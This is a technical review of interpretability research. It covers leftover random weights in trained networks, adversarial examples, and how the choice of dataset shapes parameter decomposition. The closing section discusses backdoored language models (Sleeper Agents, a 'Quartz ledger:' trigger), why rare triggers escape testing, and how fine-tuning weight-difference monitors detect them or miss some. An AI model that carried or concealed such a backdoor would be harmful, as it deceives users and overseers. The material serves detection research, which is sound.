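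W_T v = W_0 v

The trained layer responds to v exactly as it did before training. Averaging gradients over a batch, or over recent steps as momentum does, doesn't change this, because the averages are still sums of the same kind.

Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the two inputs are always equal in training, and the correct output is 6x₂. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.5, they always receive the same gradient, so training raises both by 3.1, to 3.4 and 2.6. The difference between them is still 0.8. On the input (1, −1), which never occurred in training, the network outputs this difference, which comes entirely from the random starting weights.

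Real inputs rarely have no variation at all along a direction. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 153 of MNIST's 784 dimensions account for 95% of the variance in its images. The other dimensions still vary a little, so training changes the weights along them, but slowly. If we train a single weight on half the squared error, each step multiplies its distance from the best value by 1 − ηs², where η is the learning rate and s² is the mean square of the weight's input. With η = 0.01 and s = 1, the distance falls almost to zero within 1,000 steps. With s = 0.001, 100,000 steps reduce it by only 0.1%.

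Token embeddings in language models are a clear case. Each token has its own input embedding, which receives a gradient only when the token appears in the input. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses this to find tokens that rarely appeared in training. In models with separate input and output embeddings, only weight decay changes the input embedding of an absent token. Weight decay shrinks the embedding, so an unusually short one suggests that the token was rare or absent in training. Output embeddings change even for absent tokens, because every training step lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens. This pushes the output embeddings of tokens that are never correct in a shared direction.

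Such tokens exist because developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes the erratic output that can result when someone enters one.

### Weight decay, Adam and moving activations

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the strength of the decay. Along directions that the data uses, the gradient can restore what the decay removes. Along unused directions nothing restores it, so after T steps the fraction of the random start that remains is

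(1 − ηλ)^T

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of a weight's initial value remains after 100,000 steps. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero instead, its average is half as high, and about 22% remains. At the constant rate, these settings would leave about 70% after the 11,933 steps that Turner, Wu and Batson used for their tiny language model.

Adam, a common optimizer for language models, can change weights along unused directions even without weight decay. It divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Suppose an input x₁ is always twice another input x₂, and their weights are w₁ and w₂. Plain gradient descent moves w₁ twice as far as w₂, so w₁ − 2w₂ never changes. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − 2w₂ changes. But if an input is always zero, such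 as a pixel that is always black, the gradients for its weights are also zero, and those weights keep their random initial values.

In deeper layers, the inputs are activations, which change as the earlier layers learn. The argument still applies, but it has to cover every activation the layer received during training. A direction that is inactive in the finished network may have been active at step 100, so the weights that act on it could contain traces of early learning as well as their random initial values.

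### Activations that no input produces

Some activation directions are unused whatever the input. If a linear layer turns 10 numbers into 50, its outputs span at most 10 of the 50 dimensions. The next layer's weights along the other 40 are always multiplied by zero, so we could change them without affecting the network's behaviour. We can find these directions without any data by comparing the two matrices. SVD of the second matrix alone, however, might rank one of these unused directions first.

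ReLUs complicate this because they bend the set of possible activations so that it usually spans more dimensions. They also rule out every activation vector with a negative entry. A claim about every vector in a layer's input space is therefore stronger than a claim about every input to the network, and it may cover many vectors that no input can produce.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a related result about steering, in which researchers add a vector to a language model's activations to change its behavior. A prompt is a finite list of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so prompts can produce only countably many activation states, and almost every point in the continuous activation space is not produced by any prompt. For models with smooth activation functions and random initial weights, they prove that a steered state has zero probability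 of exactly matching the state that any given prompt produces. Researchers could choose the vector to force a match at one token, but the states at the next token would almost surely differ.

The theorem doesn't establish how close a prompt could come to a steered state, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. It also doesn't imply that any weights are unused. Even if (1, 0) and (0, 1) were the only reachable states in a plane, any nonzero pair of weights would respond to at least one of them, because no direction in the plane is orthogonal to both. Similarly, 4,096 token embeddings in a 256-dimensional residual stream will almost certainly leave no direction completely unused. There are exact exceptions. For example, GPT-2's normalization step subtracts the average of the stream's entries, so a change that raises every entry equally never reaches the next matrix.

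### Following the starting weights through training

*Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) measures how much of a network's random initialization survives training. With the training procedure fixed, the final weights are a function of the initial ones. The paper computes the derivative of every final weight with respect to every initial weight, which gives a matrix called the training Jacobian, and then takes its singular value decomposition. Each singular value is the factor by which training scales a small change to the initial weights along a particular direction. Training preserves the size of the change if the value is 1, magnifies it if the value is above 1, and shrinks it if the value is below 1.

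A value of 1 suggests that training ignored a direction. In the simple case where the loss is quadratic with curvature c along that direction, gradient descent with very small steps multiplies the distance from the minimum by e^(−ct) after time t. This factor stays at 1 only when c is zero, which means the loss is flat along that direction.

The network had 64 hidden neurons and 4,810 parameters and was trained on small images of handwritten digits. About 3,000 of the singular values were very close to 1, and the corresponding input and output directions were nearly identical, so training left changes to the initial weights almost unmodified along most directions. It magnified changes along about 500 directions and shrank them along about 750.

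Belrose and Scherlis then altered the trained network along each direction and compared its predictions. Changes along the 3,000 preserved directions had virtually no effect on its predictions for new images of digits, but they had a noticeable effect when the digits' colours were inverted. They had about as much effect as changes along the other directions when the images were white noise.

The preserved directions depended mainly on the images. They were similar in networks with different random starts and in a network trained with shuffled labels. A network trained on white noise had very few, which fits the span argument, since noise varies in every direction. But directions that are exactly flat probably explain only some of the 3,000. Before training, only about 600 directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions for the test images. Many of the others may have had too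 small an effect for 25 passes through the data to change the weights much along them.

These networks were tiny even by 2024 standards. The pair repeated the calculation for LeNet-5, an image classifier with 61,706 parameters, which they trained using Adam and no weight decay. Most singular values were again very close to 1, so Adam's gradient rescaling doesn't seem to remove the effect. Finding the singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days, and they did not have the directions in time to test what they do. For the tiny language model that Turner, Wu and Batson studied, the same matrix would have about 8 trillion entries.

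Cruder evidence comes from much larger models. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) tracked whether individual weights stay positive or negative during training. If training scrambled the signs, half of them would end up different. In one transformer, the share that had changed rose early on but stayed well below half. They also trained models with between about 30 million and over 10 billion parameters, and sign changes became rarer as the models grew. The final signs look much like random ones, apparently because most of them are unchanged from the random initialization.

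A large network can keep most of the signs of its random initial weights even when training determines most of what it computes. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix starts with independent random entries of standard deviation 1, and training adds ⅓ to some entries and subtracts ⅓ from the others, in a coordinated pattern that reads one direction and writes one direction. Only about 13% of the signs change. The random part can't stretch any input by more than a factor of about 63, but the learned pattern stretches inputs along the direction it reads by a factor of 333, so the strongest mechanism in the matrix is learned.

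We can look for signs of training without data by comparing a weight matrix's singular values with those of pure noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) did this for the Pythia language models. The attention output matrices stayed relatively close to noise, while the query matrices and the matrices in later layers developed large singular values that noise would not produce. This suggests which matrices training changed most, but not whether the part that still looks like noise affects the model's output on any input.

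### Adversarial examples from leftover weights

Melamed and colleagues proved that leftover random weights create adversarial examples in a simple kind of network. The network has m ReLU neurons and a single output, whose sign gives the class. Gradient descent trains only the weights into the neurons. The training examples lie in a subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused, so each neuron keeps its random initial weights along those ℓ dimensions.

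They first show that the output is sensitive to the unused directions. If k neurons are active on an input from the subspace, then with high probability the slope of the output in the steepest unused direction is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

The slope is about 0.35 when half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are unused. If it stayed the same, a step of length 3 would be enough to change the output by about 1. That step is small compared with an input of 10,000 entries of size 1, which has a length of 100.

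The slope may change because the step can open or close gates, so their main theorem uses a more carefully chosen step. To lower the output, we add up the leftover weights of all the neurons that lower it and subtract those of all the neurons that raise it. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so each neuron responds mainly to its own part of the sum. The step therefore makes the neurons that lower the output more active, but not the others. A large enough step changes the predicted class. The same direction works for every input in that class, and the opposite direction works for the other class.

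Such a step moves the input away from all possible examples of both classes, so it is no reason to classify the input differently. The bound on the step's length grows with the network's output, and the step can be much shorter than the input when the input is near the decision boundary.

The theorem applies only when there are many more unused dimensions than neurons. By its formula, a network with 100 neurons and a million inputs would need about 73,000 unused dimensions. Melamed and colleagues attribute this requirement to their method of proof. They also observed the effect in deeper networks, including a three-layer network trained on MNIST images that they had reduced to 32 dimensions. Starting the first layer with smaller random weights made this network harder to attack, both along the unused dimensions and when any change to the input was allowed. It made almost no difference to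 attacks within the 32 dimensions, so leftover weights can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

Weight decay should help in the same way as smaller initial weights, because it shrinks the leftover weights by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T. It would not necessarily remove weaknesses that the network learned. For instance, the edge pixels that Pearce and colleagues attacked were active in a few training images, so their weights were not purely random leftovers.

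A description of what a network has learned can reasonably leave out what remains of its random initial weights, since this would differ with a different random start. It still has to be included when predicting the network's response to an arbitrary input.

### Learned structure that most data doesn't use

Training can shape even a direction that has no effect on ordinary data. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found a clear example in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to predict sequences of symbols. A table gave the probability of each symbol based on the one or more symbols before it, and each table was a separate task. Three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks supplied the other 10%. With 1,024 rare tasks, each supplied about one sequence in 10,000. They then tested the transformers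 on new tables.

When there were few rare tasks, the transformers mainly identified which training task a sequence came from. When there were many, they learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new tasks. The activations that supported this estimation were nearly at right angles to those that identified the common tasks.

Yan and colleagues tested this by removing a single direction from the activations. In the model for sequences where each symbol depends on the previous three, removing the direction that mattered most for new tasks raised the loss by 0.28 nats on those tasks but by only 0.002 nats on in-distribution sequences. Removing random directions had almost no effect on new tasks. The effect was smaller in models for simpler sequences, at 0.03 and 0.04 nats.

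Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles to any small set of directions, so the angle alone is not evidence of learning. The change in overlap during training is better evidence. Early on, the directions that mattered for new tasks overlapped with the common-task directions 5 to 9 times as much as chance would predict, and this overlap fell to the chance level as the transformer learned to handle new tasks.

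This result is compatible with the span argument, because gradients from the rare tasks built the new directions. When the researchers removed several of these directions at once, the network did worse on both the rare training tasks and new tasks. But anyone who tested the network only on the three common tasks could think these directions were left over from initialization. A copy of the initial weights would help avoid this mistake, since subtracting it from the trained weights shows what training changed (and may reveal something about the training data).

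Training can also leave behind mechanisms that it built and then stopped using. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. They then tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Some models followed the nesting rule, some followed the counting rule, and a third group relied only on the first bracket.

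The first-bracket rule would have misclassified half of the badly formed training strings, so these models could not have been using it on ordinary data. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned this shortcut early and later suppressed it, but only on strings like those in training. They call it a vestigial circuit, although the network learned it, unlike a random leftover. The shortcut governed only one-layer models trained without weight decay. Other one-layer models often seemed to use it temporarily during training.

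Their study mainly aimed to predict how a model would treat unusual strings by observing it on ordinary ones. Some models had attention heads that tracked nesting errors in ordinary strings, and these models usually followed the nesting rule on unusual strings too. But the heads did not always cause this behaviour. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, models with one type of error-tracking head became worse at applying the nesting rule to unusual strings, while models with another type improved.

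The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unusual strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24. So if deleting part of a network changes nothing on ordinary data, that is weak evidence that the part does nothing elsewhere. A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. A similar attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new kinds of sentences, even though disrupting the pattern left the outputs essentially unchanged.

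The researchers made these predictions by comparing many small models whose behaviour on unusual inputs they could check. With a single large model, they would have no such set of models from which to learn which internal patterns go with which behaviour.

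## How does the choice of dataset shape parameter decomposition?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of components. It can work on a single network, but it needs a dataset as well as the weights, because it finds the components by checking which parts of the weights the network needs for each input. The same weights can therefore give different components on different data.

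### Three requirements

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues derive three requirements from the principle that the shortest description is the best one. Only the first requirement can be checked without data.

| Requirement | How the methods measure it | Does it use data? |
|---|---|---|
| The components sum to the network's weights | Squared difference between the sum and the weights | No |
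| The network needs few components on any one input | Components needed to reproduce the output, averaged over the data | Yes |
| Each component is simple | Rank of the components in use, or how often the network needs each one | Yes |

The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, which can be computed without data. But the original method adds up the ranks only of the components in use on each input, so a complicated component adds nothing to the sum if the network never uses it on the dataset.

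The sum requirement rules out very little, because one could choose any components and then add a last one equal to the remainder. SVD also satisfies it, using rank-one components and no data. The simplicity requirement mainly rules out the trivial answer in which the whole network is a single component. The choice among the remaining decompositions is mostly determined by the requirement that each input use few components, and whether a decomposition meets that requirement depends on which inputs one tries.

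### When does an input need a component?

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output on a given input. It kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. Like the Fisher estimate, a gradient can be a poor guide to the effect of deleting a component. For example, if an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its scores have almost no effect, but a large change can move its attention to another token. The user also had to choose k in advance, and each component had as many parameters as the whole network.

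Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), replaced the gradients with a test based on removing components. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents uvᵀ, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and unlike the pieces from SVD, the subcomponents can read directions that aren't at right angles to each other.

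Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which can differ from input to input. If g is 0, one can remove any share of the subcomponent without changing the output. If g is 1, one can't remove any of it. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so a second network learns to predict it. Training penalizes high values of g, and it also penalizes changes in the output when parts of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are missing. To remove those parts, it multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

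m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent keeps its full strength whatever r is. If g is 0, then m equals r, so the subcomponent may be fully on, half on or absent. SPD draws each r at random.

The output has to stay the same under every combination of these removals, which is a much stricter test than removing all the unneeded subcomponents together. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

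In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues explain that, without this stricter test, a decomposition could have a separate component for each training input that reproduces the network's output on that input, plus one more component to make them all sum to the network's weights. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table of the dataset and would reveal nothing about how the network works. The stricter test rejects this decomposition because leaving another input's component partly on would make the output wrong.

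Random values of r rarely produce the worst combination. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts r to change the output as much as possible. When the group trained without this optimizer, an adversary could find removals that made the outputs worse than random ones.

### Three mechanisms that look like one

A small example shows how much these tests depend on the data. Suppose a layer has the weights

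W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each term is a mechanism that reads one direction and writes another. In the data, v₁ and v₂ always arrive together in equal amounts, and v₃ never arrives. Every input is then c(v₁ + v₂) for some number c, and the layer outputs c(u₁ + u₂). A single component gives the same output:

P = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

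The ½ is there because the dot product of v₁ + v₂ with itself is 2. Subtracting P from W leaves

W − P = ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ

Both terms give zero on every input in the data, so they count as inactive. P is the better explanation by the method's criteria because it has rank one, like each of the original mechanisms, and each input needs only P instead of two components.

Now suppose the data changes but W doesn't. If the inputs start to include v₃, the layer needs u₃v₃ᵀ to compute its output. If v₁ appears alone, W outputs u₁ but P outputs ½(u₁ + u₂), so P no longer reproduces W's output.

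Whether the method then finds the two original mechanisms depends on how often each kind of input occurs. The table shows how many components each kind of input needs with the original pair and with another pair that has the same sum.

| Components | v₁ alone | v₂ alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (u₁ + u₂)v₁ᵀ and u₂(v₂ − v₁)ᵀ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If v₁ and v₂ arrive together half the time and each arrives alone a quarter of the time, the original pair needs 1.5 components on average and the other pair needs 1.25, so the method should select the wrong pair. If they arrive together a fifth of the time and each arrives alone two fifths of the time, the original pair needs only 1.2 components on average, while the other pair needs 1.4. In general, each component can be inactive on only one of the three kinds of input, so the original pair is best only when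 inputs containing both v₁ and v₂ are the rarest kind. A dataset can therefore include every kind of input needed to distinguish two mechanisms and still cause the method to mix them.

The example depends on v₁ and v₂ always occurring together in equal amounts. If their proportions varied, u₂(v₂ − v₁)ᵀ would become active on joint inputs, and parameter decomposition would select the original pair.

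### Robustness to removal and to new inputs

The adversarial test doesn't reveal that P has merged two mechanisms or that v₃ is missing. The adversary varies r, which sets how far to remove the unneeded components, but not the input. W − P outputs zero on every input in the data, so removing any fraction of it leaves the output unchanged, and the decomposition passes the test perfectly. But on the input v₃, which isn't in the data, W outputs u₃ and P outputs zero.

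For each matrix, VPD puts whatever its subcomponents fail to capture into a delta-component, which is the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents. The subcomponents and delta-component therefore always sum exactly to the original matrix. The delta-component's causal importance is fixed at 0, so training the decomposition tests whether the network can do without it on every input in the data. It may contain small fitting errors, random starting weights that the network's original training never changed, or whole mechanisms that the network never uses on the data.

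Another penalty keeps the delta-component small, which favors moving unused structure into subcomponents that aren't needed on any input. In the example, these could be u₃v₃ᵀ and ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ. They could also be mixtures of the two, because the data doesn't favor any one way of splitting the leftover matrix. The sum still contains the weights that respond to v₃, but nothing in the data separates them from the rest.

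### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all the weight matrices of their four-layer language model except those that encode and output tokens. They allotted these 24 matrices a total of 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up with an average causal importance above one in a million, and the model needed 205 of them at a typical token. They had a language model label the 10,000 most frequently used subcomponents, because the rest had too few examples to label reliably.

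With every subcomponent on and the delta-components removed, the loss on new text from the same collection rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the subcomponents that had any causal importance at each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The adversary did far more damage, moving the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 optimization steps and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. So even on familiar kinds of text, removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts ruins the model's predictions.

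The group thinks much greater robustness is possible but doesn't want complete robustness. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, and most of it cancels. An unrestricted adversary could remove all the mechanisms whose noise is negative and leave the positive ones, a combination nobody would choose when editing a model. In the evaluation above, the group therefore made the adversary use the same values of r for every passage in a batch.

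The data also affects the causal importances indirectly. The network that predicts them was trained on the same text as the subcomponents. Going by its published dimensions, it has about eight times as many parameters as the language model. On unfamiliar input, it could assign low importance to a subcomponent that the model's output depends on.

VPD did not produce a unique decomposition even when the weights and data were both fixed. The group ran it from two random starts and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, well above the 0.01 measured before training but far from agreement. The group suspects that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

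### Attention with and without data

One of the most useful results of VPD is a way to take attention scores apart, and it shows what the weights contribute and what the data adds. An attention head's score for a pair of tokens is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix, which acts on the current token, and one from the key matrix, which acts on the earlier token. Each term multiplies three numbers:

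- how far the current token's activations extend along the direction that the query subcomponent reads
- a number that depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens
- how far the earlier token's activations extend along the direction that the key subcomponent reads

Bushnaq and colleagues use the middle number, suitably scaled, as a static measure of how strongly two subcomponents interact, and the product of all three numbers as a data-dependent measure.

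Even the static measure requires one fact from the data: whether the activations are usually positive or negative. Negating both u and v leaves uvᵀ unchanged but flips the sign of the middle number, so that sign can't be interpreted without this fact. The group determines the usual sign of the activations from the tokens where each subcomponent is important, and acknowledges that this is cheating slightly.

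The two measures agree best for subcomponents that the model nearly always uses. For example, query subcomponent 316 in the second layer is important at 96.7% of tokens, and key subcomponent 329 at 99.8%. Their static interaction is strong at short distances in several heads, which suggests that together they direct attention to recent tokens. Deleting the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting any other query subcomponent in that layer had no clear effect.

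The weight-only and data-dependent measures differ when one subcomponent of a pair is unimportant at many tokens. The same query subcomponent also interacts with key subcomponent 119 in almost every head, most strongly at longer distances. Key subcomponent 119 is important at only 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and". The data-dependent measure shows that the pair directs attention to the ends of earlier phrases and sentences, while the weights alone suggest a general tendency to attend further back.

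In another case, the static measure explained why query subcomponent 308 is usually important only after words like "it" or "there", even though it responds to most verbs, such as "is" and "seems". Its strongest static interactions that vary with distance are with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", so it has little to interact with if neither word has appeared. These possible partners can be identified from the weights, but when they are present depends on the text. Running the model also revealed a flaw, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

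The group then asked whether the heads that attend to recent tokens move the same information. They compared the directions that the heads read and write, first unweighted and then weighted by how much the activations vary along each direction, using the activation covariance. Without weighting, two heads stood out as more alike than random matrices. With weighting, the same two heads seemed to write in quite different directions. Most of the differences from random were small, so this is weak evidence about what the heads do, but it shows that weighting by the data can change which heads look alike.

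### Choosing the data on purpose

If the components depend on the dataset, one can choose a dataset that uses only the mechanisms of interest. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, show why running the usual method on a few inputs is not enough. The activations on those inputs cover only a few directions, so the components can take arbitrary values along the others. The components reproduce the network's outputs on the chosen inputs, but deleting one can have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

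The method therefore uses two streams of data. On the target inputs, an adversary can remove the delta-component, so the subcomponents must reproduce the outputs on their own. On ordinary text, the delta-component stays fully on. The method penalizes the causal importance of the subcomponents in both streams but exempts the delta-component, so the penalty is lowest when mechanisms that the target inputs don't use are left in the delta-component. In this version, the delta-component contains most of the network by design.

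Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", on the same four-layer language model, which correctly continues them with "np" and "pd". The targeted method found 77 subcomponents, while the decomposition based on general text used 1,708 on the same two prompts. They explain that subcomponents merge when they are always active together in constant proportions, as u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ did in P. The prompts vary too little to distinguish many of the mechanisms, so neither number is the correct count.

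A targeted decomposition can still be useful for editing. In a 12-layer model, it found 248 subcomponents for the same two prompts. Deleting those specific to one prompt removed that prompt's completion while changing the model's predictions on other text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01. Swapping the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write made the model complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". When the decomposition used only the two prompts and no ordinary text, deleting any subcomponent had large side effects. Both decompositions reproduced the model's behaviour on the prompts, so the difference in side effects is good evidence that adding ordinary text improved the components.

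A decomposition with a broader target, CSS (the code that sets the appearance of web pages), produced 1,638 subcomponents in the four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model built from these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested. On English text, this model tended to predict "the" repeatedly. Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, including one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

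The delta-component can also hide mechanisms that the target inputs do use. To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy transformer to copy a number, randomly switching off one of its two attention layers during training so that either layer could do the copying alone. Because the method favors fewer components, it left out many of the backup subcomponents. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, but not in the one for the numpy and pandas prompts. Deleting only the mechanisms the method found might therefore leave a working backup in place.

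### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, don't require components to sum to the weights. For each input, they pick another input at random and measure how far apart the network's two outputs are. The gradient of this distance shows how changing each weight would move the outputs closer together or further apart. Their method then looks for a set of directions in weight space, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct the gradient for any one pair.

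In a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, the method found one direction for each feature. Its reconstruction error was 19%, which the paper attributes to interference when several features are active at once. Moving the weights along one feature's direction mainly changed the outputs for inputs that contained that feature.

This method depends on data in two ways, through the inputs and through the outputs chosen for comparison. Chrisman and colleagues also considered comparing each output with the average output, but the average might not resemble any output the network produces.

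In the three-mechanism example, the gradient for W on any input is a multiple of δ(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, where δ depends on the outputs being compared. The method would therefore find only directions that read v₁ + v₂ and miss any that reads v₃. Because the directions don't have to sum to W, no remainder would show that anything is missing.

### Is needing few components the right criterion?

In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked Sharkey, one of the inventors of APD, whether the method would merge a car's speedometer with its steering wheel, since both are in use whenever the car is moving. Sharkey replied that it depends on what one wants the car to do. If the goal is to get from A to B and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it changes nothing. Brakes are easier to separate from the engine, because the car doesn't need them all the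 time. Sharkey agreed that the dataset has to include all the cases in which two mechanisms could be told apart.

Filan also asked why one should minimize the number of components per input instead of the total. Sharkey answered that training averages over many inputs, so it should favour components that different inputs can share. Results from VPD provide some support for this. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, the number in regular use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. In activation-based methods they tested for comparison, the number grew almost in proportion to the number available.

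The criterion also has a drawback, which Sharkey accepts. A network trained only on modular addition might use all its mechanisms on every input, and APD might then return the whole network as one component. Sharkey regards such networks as unusual and expects language models to be more divisible. The VPD group is less certain about how to measure simplicity, and says the shortest description of the weights in use may not be the shortest description of the computation.

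Sharkey calls dependence on the input distribution "in some senses unavoidable", because what a network does depends on its input. Sharkey proposes using as broad a dataset as possible. Ideally, a decomposition based on a model's training text would match one based on a scrambled version of that text, although Sharkey expects the match to fail if the data is unusual enough. This approach is reasonable for explaining the network's behaviour on a broad range of inputs, but less satisfactory for finding out what it would do on inputs that nobody thought to include.

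In principle, the method should be able to find rare mechanisms. Suppose the network needs a component on only one input in a million. Averaging over the data shrinks the penalty for counting the component as important on that input and the error from leaving it out by the same factor, so the choice depends on how much the component changes the output when the network uses it. This is an advantage over ranking weights by scores such as Fisher information. In practice, a training run may include too few examples to learn the component. If the data contains no examples, as with v₃ or a backdoor whose trigger never appears, leaving the mechanism out adds no error, so nothing in training favors finding it.

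## Do rare triggers require analysis that covers all inputs?

Backdoors are the main practical reason to want an explanation of a network that doesn't depend on a dataset. A trigger can be missing from every input researchers think to try, but the weights that respond to it are still in the network. This is a strong argument against relying on ordinary data alone, but a weaker one for analysing all inputs, because the methods that have found backdoors in weights mostly use narrower information, such as a trusted earlier version of the same model.

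### Why testing and averaging miss a trigger

A network can behave well on every test input and badly on an input that nobody tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors that persisted through safety training. One test model based on their work has the trigger "Current year: 2024".

If a trigger appears in one input in a billion, the chance that a million random tests include it is

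1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. A 95% chance would take about three billion tests. A secret phrase is far harder to find by guessing. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the model reads as four tokens. Its vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four, and a million random guesses have about one chance in six trillion of including the right one.

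Failures this rare can still matter once a model is widely used. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day, so a one-in-a-billion failure could happen daily. An attacker who knows the trigger can also use it deliberately.

Methods that rank the parts of a network by average effect can also miss rare triggers. Even a large weight that acts only on a trigger gets a low score if the trigger is rare in the data, and a score of zero if the trigger is absent. Someone who simplifies a copy of the network by deleting low-scoring parts could therefore delete the backdoor and find nothing wrong with the copy, while the original still had the backdoor.

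The weights determine what the network does on the trigger, so they contain whatever implements the backdoor, even if nobody has seen the trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gives this as a reason to analyse weights, but adds that it doesn't prove such analysis works better than testing. The caution is sensible, because a matrix can contain a mechanism that nobody is able to recognize. A worst-case proof would cover every input, but nobody can yet produce a useful one for a large language model.

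### Monitoring what fine-tuning changed

One way to narrow the search is to look only at what changed. Attackers often plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, and the model from before this step may be publicly available. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the earlier weights from the later ones:

ΔW = W_post − W_base

When a layer's weights change by ΔW, its output for activations a changes by ΔW a. The method applies SVD to ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix.

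A backdoor could plausibly show up among these directions. Gradient descent changes a layer's weights only along the inputs it trains on, so examples that share a trigger may leave a change concentrated in a few directions. Subtracting the base model's weights also removes most of what was already there, including remnants of the random initialization.

Finding the directions takes no data, but using them to flag inputs does. Zhong and Raghunathan run the fine-tuned model on about 50,000 ordinary chats, none of which has to contain a trigger. For each direction, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations. They then flag any new input whose similarity falls outside one of these ranges, and widen that range to include it.

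If new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance of a false alarm is limited. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the n, so it has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum along one direction. The chance that it does so along at least one of t directions is at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs.

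The 2025 workshop version of *Watch the Weights* reported that the method stopped up to 100% of attacks, with a false positive rate below 1.2%. Zhong and Raghunathan later retrained some of their test models on better data and obtained these results:

| How the backdoor was trained | Models | Triggered responses flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 5 | 100% for four models, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
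| Fine-tuning all the weights | 9, each at five stages of training | 100% for two kinds of trigger, 93.3% for a third | 0.56–0.60% |
| Training on poisoned human feedback | 5 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The 93% to 100% range in their introduction leaves out the model at 66.7%, which had three alternative triggers. Two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appear in ordinary chats, which would have widened the normal range. But when they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words probably aren't the whole explanation.

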